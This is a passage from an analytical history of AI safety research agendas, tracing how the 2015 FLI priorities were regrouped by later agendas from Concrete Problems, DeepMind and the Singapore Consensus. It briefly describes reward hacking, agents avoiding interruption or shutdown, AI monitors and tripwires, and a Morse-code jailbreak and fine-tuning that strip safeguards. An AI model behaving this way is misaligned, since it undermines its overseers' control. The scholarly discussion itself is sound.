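The award list fits this explanation. The call advertised project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, but ten of the 32 were below that range and none was above $343,000. Five were between $98,000 and $101,000, which suggests applicants were aiming for the limit. Open Philanthropy later noticed that many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Deep learning researchers, whom technology companies were recruiting heavily, probably had less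 reason than most to apply for grants of this size.

The call may also have deterred them. It referred applicants to documents that contained almost nothing about neural networks, and it discouraged projects that companies might fund, when many companies already funded deep learning.

### Papers, tools and the question of credit

Eighteen months after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reported that, by the Future of Life Institute's count, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The papers are probably the 43 listed in the institute's "Selection of Publications". Several of these are working papers or technical reports, and one dates from 2013, two years before the grants started.

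The list still shows that most of the robustness projects produced something close to what they had promised. Ziebart's group extended its method for handling covariate shift from classification to regression, the prediction of quantities. Dietterich's group calculated how much data certain anomaly detectors need. Ermon's group published four papers on sampling, counting and related problems, and Platzer's group contributed to a new version of its proof tool, KeYmaera X. Liang's group built a system for interpreting language that answers only when all models consistent with the training data produce the same answer.

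The list also includes the two best-known papers on control from this period, one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and one on safely interruptible agents. It has no paper on evasion, poisoning or altered images, but it was compiled only about a year after Rubinstein and Li started.

Attacks on learned models did come up at "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop that Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and others held at a major machine learning conference in June 2016. Participants discussed how to protect classifiers from attacks on both training and test data. Open Philanthropy thought the event had been good for the field. It also helped connect people, and two grantees, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, joined review panel member Dario Amodei in writing one of the 2016 laboratory agendas.

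In 2018 Liang and two members of his group, Aditi Raghunathan and Steinhardt, published one of the first *certified defences* against adversarial examples. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and the training also produced a proof that no attack changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could raise the network's error above 35 per cent. This is close to the guarantees Liang had proposed in 2015, although his abstract was about changing conditions and did not mention attackers.

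Both the 2015 programme and Open Philanthropy appear to have supported the work, so it is hard to say how much the 2015 grant contributed. By then Open Philanthropy had begun a separate grant of $1,337,600 to Liang's group for July 2017 to July 2021, more than five times the 2015 award. Steinhardt and Liang might have worked on the problem without either grant, since adversarial examples were a popular subject by 2017.

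Several other projects extended their leaders' existing methods, as Ziebart's and Platzer's did. This is normal in research and often efficient, but it makes the effect of a grant hard to isolate. After the first round, Open Philanthropy became more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The institute had told applicants that it would not fund such proposals.

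Open Philanthropy had mixed views of the whole programme. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Of the roughly eight projects Open Philanthropy's own money had made possible, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

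These judgements came partly from Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document and helped run the grant programme before joining Open Philanthropy. He had low confidence in some of them because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth.

The programme may have had more influence through larger funders. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the institute's open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity around the grants might have contributed to DARPA's explainable AI programme, but had no specific evidence of a connection.

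## How later laboratory agendas redrew the division

In June 2016, almost a year after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published a new list of safety problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Three of the six researchers worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI and two at universities. They limited the list to accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by the poor design of an AI system. They supported work on security, fairness, economics and policy but left it to others.

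Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion of the subject "very hypothetical and speculative". That description fits the 2015 document's long-term half better than its short-term half, which dealt with operating-system kernels and self-driving cars. Amodei and colleagues mention the 2015 document near the end of their paper, among other calls for work on safety, and note that it covers several other topics and includes a "(briefer) discussion of AI-related accidents".

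### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

If the designers choose the wrong objective, the robot may cause *side effects*, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for change from the reward:

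d(sᵢ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the room's initial state, sᵢ is its current state, and d measures the distance between them. But penalizing this distance gives the robot a reason to undo changes that people make, for example by putting back a chair that someone has just moved. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but they would then have to define what doing nothing means for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

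A wrong objective can also lead to *reward hacking*. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make more messes to clean.

Sometimes the designers can recognise good work but don't have time to check it often enough. Suppose a user needs two hours to judge fully how well the robot has cleaned, and the robot needs 10,000 practice runs. Judging them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Amodei and colleagues call this problem *scalable oversight*. They suggest showing the robot the full judgement for only a few runs, from which it could learn which quicker checks to trust, such as asking the user "is the room clean?" Judging one run in a hundred would take 200 hours.

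Even with the right objective, a robot can do harm while it learns. Many learning programs sometimes try a random action to see if it works better. Suppose the robot has 50 actions to choose from, one of which is to push a wet mop into an electrical socket. If it takes 10,000 actions a day and picks one in a hundred of them at random, it will push the mop into the socket about twice a day. *Safe exploration* means learning without such experiments. The three slogans in the 2015 document are about a system that is already built, so they barely cover harm during training.

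The last problem is *distributional shift*, discussed earlier. A robot trained to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office dog with soap. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well in situations distributed differently from those in its training, and that detects when it is performing badly.

### DeepMind's test for a wrong specification

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind turned several of these problems into simple test environments for reinforcement learning agents. The agent receives a reward R, but the researchers score it with a performance function R* that it never sees. An environment poses a *specification* problem if R and R* differ, and a *robustness* problem if they are the same but the agent can still fail.

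A robot vacuum cleaner has a specification problem if it is rewarded for the dirt it collects when its owner wants a clean floor. It has a robustness problem if its reward is right but it learned in rooms without stairs and falls down the first staircase it meets. The hidden function R* corresponds to D, what people actually want from the system. Researchers can write D down for a toy world, but nobody can for an office or a city. The test therefore defines the two kinds of problem well but is much less useful for diagnosing a real accident.

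DeepMind's test also draws the line in a different place from the 2015 document. A robot might swallow an earring because its engineers assumed that every small object on the floor is dirt. For Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, the fault is a false assumption about the environment. Under DeepMind's test, the problem is one of specification if the reward ignores lost property, but one of robustness if the reward penalizes removing valuables and the robot mistook the earring for a crumb.

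Off switches also changed category. The 2015 document had put them under "control", but Leike, Ortega and colleagues classed an agent's willingness to be interrupted as a specification problem, because the visible reward gives the agent no reason to accept interruption, while the hidden score penalizes avoiding it.

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team added a third part, dividing AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Specification defines the system's purpose, and robustness means that the system withstands disturbances. Assurance covers ways to monitor a system in operation and enforce limits on it, from studying a network's inner workings to interrupting it. Most of what the 2015 document calls control therefore falls under assurance, but the team listed formal verification under robustness, as one way to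 prevent failures.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concerns general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents built on them, and divides research into three areas: risk assessment, development and control. The development area follows what the paper calls a classic safety engineering framework, in which engineers specify what a system should do, validate the specification, build the system and verify that it does what they specified.

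Russell and Tegmark were on the eight-member planning committee that wrote the first draft, and Tegmark was also one of five writing coordinators. The contributors included Richard Mallah, who had given "major input" to the 2015 document, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 agenda.

The glossary pairs verification with "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" Both slogans follow the 2015 wording rather than Boehm's. The glossary omits the third 2015 slogan, about fixing a system built wrong. It keeps the term "validity" but uses it to mean how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

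In 2015, control meant *meaningful human control*, but the *Singapore Consensus* uses the word for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. The monitor may be another AI system that blocks dangerous actions. One reason to use an AI monitor is Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as what it controls. A controller that can only switch a machine on or off cannot correct ten faults that each need a different response, and a person supervising a fast and capable system may also have too few responses available.

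The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that development and control overlap, depending on what counts as the system. By its definitions, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if the system includes the filter, and to control if the system is only the language model behind it.

Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area in the 2026 edition. It had been part of control, but a growing number of incidents convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. They also excluded self-driving cars as too narrow, though these had been one of the 2015 document's main examples.

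### The divisions side by side

The table follows each 2015 heading through the later agendas. Validity has two rows because its two halves went to different places.

| 2015 document | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | DeepMind, 2018 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole aim: "robust and beneficial" AI | Preventing accidents | Safe AI | Trustworthy, reliable and secure AI |
| Verification | A tool for parts of a system | Robustness | Development (verification, including testing and interpretability) |
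| Validity: wrong requirement | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight | Specification | Development (specification and validation) |
| Validity: false assumption | Distributional shift | Robustness | Development (robustness training and testing) |
| Security | Mostly left to others | Robustness (attacks on models), assurance (containment) | Development (resistance to attacks), control (containment), risk assessment (secure testing) |
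| Control | Shutdown, in passing, under side effects | Assurance | Control (monitoring and intervention) |
| No heading of its own | Safe exploration | Safe exploration, under robustness | Risk assessment, monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, societal resilience |

Later agendas split validity because its two halves, wrong requirements and false assumptions, need different kinds of work. Fixing a wrong requirement means finding out what people want. Engineers can deal with a false assumption without changing the requirement, by training or testing the model under more conditions. In 2015 there was good reason to keep the two together, because either could lead even a verified system to do harm. That reason was much weaker once most systems of interest had no proof of correctness.

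The word "assurance" has two meanings in these texts. DeepMind used it for one of three parts, the one concerned with systems in operation. The *Singapore Consensus* uses it for the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which requires specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. DeepMind's sense therefore includes control and the 2025 sense includes verification, but neither covers both headings completely.

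The meaning of "specification" also changed. In 2015 it was a formal requirement on how a system behaves in its environment. DeepMind's work on verified neural networks defined it as a relationship between a network's inputs and outputs, such as an upper limit on a particular output. That is much easier to check, but it leaves out the environment. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead proposed learning the user's intentions from data, because some of them may have no simple formal statement.

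### What happened to the word "robust"

In 2015 "robust" described the whole aim, and Russell and colleagues called all four headings areas of "robustness research". But the narrower meaning was already in use within the grant programme. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy listed "robustness to context changes" as a promising direction, alongside transparency, calibrated uncertainty and forecasting. By its account, a robust system would either keep performing well in an unfamiliar situation or recognise that it should stop relying on its existing models. Ten months later, Amodei and colleagues set almost the same two goals for distributional shift.

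The meaning of "robustness" didn't narrow steadily. In 2016 the word appeared in the name of one problem out of five. Under DeepMind's 2017 test, it covered everything that goes wrong when the reward is correct, including unsafe exploration and an agent's changes to itself. The *Singapore Consensus* describes robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail.

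That definition is fairly close to the 2015 phrase "robustly behave as intended". The main difference is that "intended" now refers to a specification, and checking whether the specification is good is a separate task called validation. A chatbot that flatters every user under all conditions is robust under the later definition if its developer specified flattery, but not in the 2015 sense, because it does not do what people want.

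The *Singapore Consensus* also includes resistance to tampering and distillation under robustness, though neither has much to do with unfamiliar situations. Tampering means changing a model's weights, and distillation means training a second model to imitate the first. Resistance to both can keep a model's abilities from people who would misuse them, but making a model hard to copy does not make it more likely to give its own users good answers.

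### From proofs to experiments

Russell and colleagues introduced verification as proof, whereas Amodei and colleagues ended each of their five main sections with "potential experiments". To study side effects, for example, they suggested having an agent move a block through a room full of vases placed differently each time. For distributional shift, they proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether it correctly estimated how unreliable its output was with noise or unfamiliar accents.

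"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system "impressive and successful", but noted that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. It described a role for verification in protecting particular components, such as the part that calculates the reward. The paper also raised the possibility of building a highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of a system within reasonable limits. Such an agent would resemble the verified monitor on the HACMS aircraft.

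Experiments suit learned systems partly because they need a less formal specification. Proving that a robot causes no side effects requires a formal definition of a side effect, while the vase experiment only requires counting the broken vases. However, the result covers only the rooms that the researchers tried. DeepMind makes a similar point about adversarial testing, which searches for inputs that break a specification. A search that finds none may have been too weak, so testing tends to make models look more reliable than they are. DeepMind's researchers therefore also worked on training networks so that their compliance could be proved, as did Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang.

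Not everyone outside the laboratories accepted the change either. In an agenda on machine learning systems, Taylor (2016) and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute still aimed for very strong guarantees, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it worked only because the system didn't know a fact it could discover or couldn't come up with a particular strategy. Experiments on today's systems can't rule out that a method depends on such limits and could fail on a more capable system.

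By 2025 laboratory agendas had moved towards experiments, and proof was one method of verification among several. The *Singapore Consensus* defines verification as providing qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees. Its methods include attacks by testers, study of a network's internal representations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test whether a safety method works. Formal verification is a special case that gives complete certainty under stated assumptions. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems isn't yet possible, but still calls for research on designs with guaranteed safety. It cites the 2024 paper co-written by Russell and Tegmark, who had also co-written the 2015 document and kept working on proof.

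### Security after software

The 2015 document treated software as the attacker's main target. Amodei and colleagues distinguished security, which concerns what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, from abuse, in which the attacker controls the system and uses it against others. They included neither in their five problems.

Attacks on learned models still appeared, as a form of reward hacking. If a neural network calculates an agent's reward, it may score some inputs far too highly, just as an image classifier gets some altered photographs wrong. An agent that searches for high reward may find these inputs. The agent's own learning process then does what an attacker would do, without any outsider. Russell and colleagues had mentioned attacks from "within" a system, but they meant an AI system escaping from a container.

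DeepMind went further in merging security with robustness. Leike, Ortega and colleagues grouped tests of agents against adversaries under the same heading as tests for distributional shift, and DeepMind later wrote of designing systems that are "secure against natural failures, not only against adversaries". Combining the two makes sense if the same weakness causes both kinds of failure, but it can hide a difference in risk, because only an adversary deliberately searches for the worst possible input.

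The *Singapore Consensus* clearly treats the model itself as a target. Attackers may attack it through its inputs, the developer's programming interface or its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few dozen steps of training on harmful data are often enough to undo its safeguards.

Many of these attackers are also not "unauthorized parties", the phrase in the 2015 definition, because they are using a public chatbot with the developer's permission. Researchers discovered only after one AI system's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. The *Singapore Consensus* still includes the older kind of security, under containment and the protection of models from theft.

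### Was the 2015 framing pre-deep-learning?

One explanation for all these changes is that the 2015 framing was "pre-deep-learning". As a statement about dates this is wrong, since a deep network had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. As an explanation it rests on four premises:

1. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pictured agents that engineers assemble from modules.
2. They paid little attention to neural networks.
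3. They relied on guarantees that don't hold for learned systems.
4. The problems they described belong to designed agents and don't carry over to trained networks.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mostly assumes that agents are built from modules. Its plan for verifying an agent part by part depends on modules, and the research it proposes on "richer kinds of agents" concerns more elaborate arrangements of them. A small exception is its call for a theory that would cover systems outside the standard agent formalism, with "powerful prediction systems" as an example. A language model trained to predict text fits that description well, but the paper does not develop the idea.

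The document's references also support the premise about neural networks. Of about 85, three are about neural networks. All three concern verification, and the newest dates from 2010. This is good evidence of the literature the document drew on, but it doesn't settle whether the document's ideas apply to neural networks.

Russell and colleagues had doubts about statistical guarantees in 2015, and a year later Amodei and colleagues expressed much the same doubts in the language of software contracts. Amodei and colleagues wrote that most machine learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which the systems are sure to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. In the notation of the 2015 document, that condition is an environmental assumption φ that is hard to check and rarely true. They added possible remedies, including models that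 need only some features of the two distributions to match. They also warned that covariate shift, the assumption behind Brian Ziebart's grant, cannot be tested without the right answers for the new data and could therefore fail silently.

The fourth premise matters most, and it fails for several of the most important problems, which can arise without an agent made of modules. The 2015 questions about how learned concepts generalise apply directly to trained networks, and Russell and colleagues also asked which kinds of "unexpected generalization" would be most dangerous in very capable systems. They hoped to use learned concepts to define tasks, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* relies on a closely related idea when it explicitly assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. The reward manipulation they predicted is part of what Amodei and colleagues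 call reward hacking.

The later turn to experiments also had a precedent in the 2015 document. Its long-term section on control proposes "test-beds" for AI systems of various capabilities and experiments on simple systems that try to avoid shutdown or acquire resources. DeepMind's small environments are similar to what it describes.

Later laboratory agendas did add some topics that the 2015 research priorities left out, including safe exploration and attacks on trained models. Scalable oversight has only a partial counterpart in the 2015 document, in its short-term advice to use human judgement for the "highest-value decisions". That advice concerned decisions a system makes in use, while Amodei and colleagues were concerned with feedback during training, when a system may need many thousands of judgements.

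"Pre-deep-learning" therefore describes the 2015 document's short-term methods fairly well but its long-term problems poorly. The document places reward manipulation and the generalisation of concepts in the half about systems that might one day outperform people at most tasks. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Much of the difference between the two agendas is in when researchers could start work. Deep learning let them start sooner by producing agents that were already finding and exploiting bugs in video games.

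### Anticipation and influence

The two documents can share an idea without one having taken it from the other. The 2015 example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is nearly the same as the 2016 example of a robot that makes messes to clean up, but the vacuum cleaner came from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which many AI researchers had read. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* proposed tripwires to detect a system that is trying to break out, and Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires" to detect reward hacking. Both papers cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a possible common source.

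Amodei and colleagues said they were inspired by informal writing by two of the six authors, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. They said their discussion of learning from occasional rewards drew heavily on an essay by one of those two. They did not organise their paper around the four headings or the formula "if φ, then ψ".

The people behind the two documents are more closely linked than the texts. Dario Amodei, as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first-round applications for the 2015 grants. Christiano led a funded project and acknowledged the grant in the 2016 paper. Steinhardt worked with Percy Liang on ideas from Liang's funded proposal. The acknowledgements in the 2016 paper include Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the 2015 document, for discussions. Two months after the paper appeared, Amodei discussed it on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Concrete Problems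 in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016).

Two of the grants resemble parts of the 2016 paper. One is Christiano's Future of Life Institute project on systems that act as their operator would have acted. It is close to the paper's problem of scalable oversight, in which the robot has to work as if the user would spend hours inspecting the result.

Liang's proposal is an even closer match. The 2016 section on distributional shift includes the proposal's plans for training under a range of conditions and for a safe fallback, its use of statistical moments, and its warning that such failures are often silent.

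That section also cites Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), which gave the general form of the three-detector comparison described earlier. The number of examples the method needs depends on how many categories the model must tell apart, not on how many parameters the model has. However much unlabelled data it has, the method cannot detect that people have swapped the meanings of two labels, say "0" and "1", because the data would look exactly the same.

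These links show that a small group of people read, funded and discussed one another's work, and that money from the 2015 programme paid for some of Christiano's time. The programme probably helped some of the ideas in the 2016 agenda develop, but the links don't show that the 2015 division shaped that agenda. Christiano and Steinhardt had their own ideas about safety, and applicants to a grant programme usually propose work that already interests them. It is also not known which applications Amodei read, or whether any of them changed his mind. The same small community could have produced both the grants and the agenda without one causing the other.

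The evidence of influence is much stronger for the *Singapore Consensus*, although it does not name the 2015 document among the research frameworks it drew on. Besides the two slogans, it repeats a sentence from a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, that "society will reject autonomous agents" without credible means of making them safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had quoted the same sentence just above their four headings. The two texts probably share this wording because Russell and Tegmark helped to write both. It shows that they kept the framework for ten years and brought it to an international meeting, where more than 100 participants could object to it. It is much weaker evidence that researchers who had no part in the 2015 document adopted its division.
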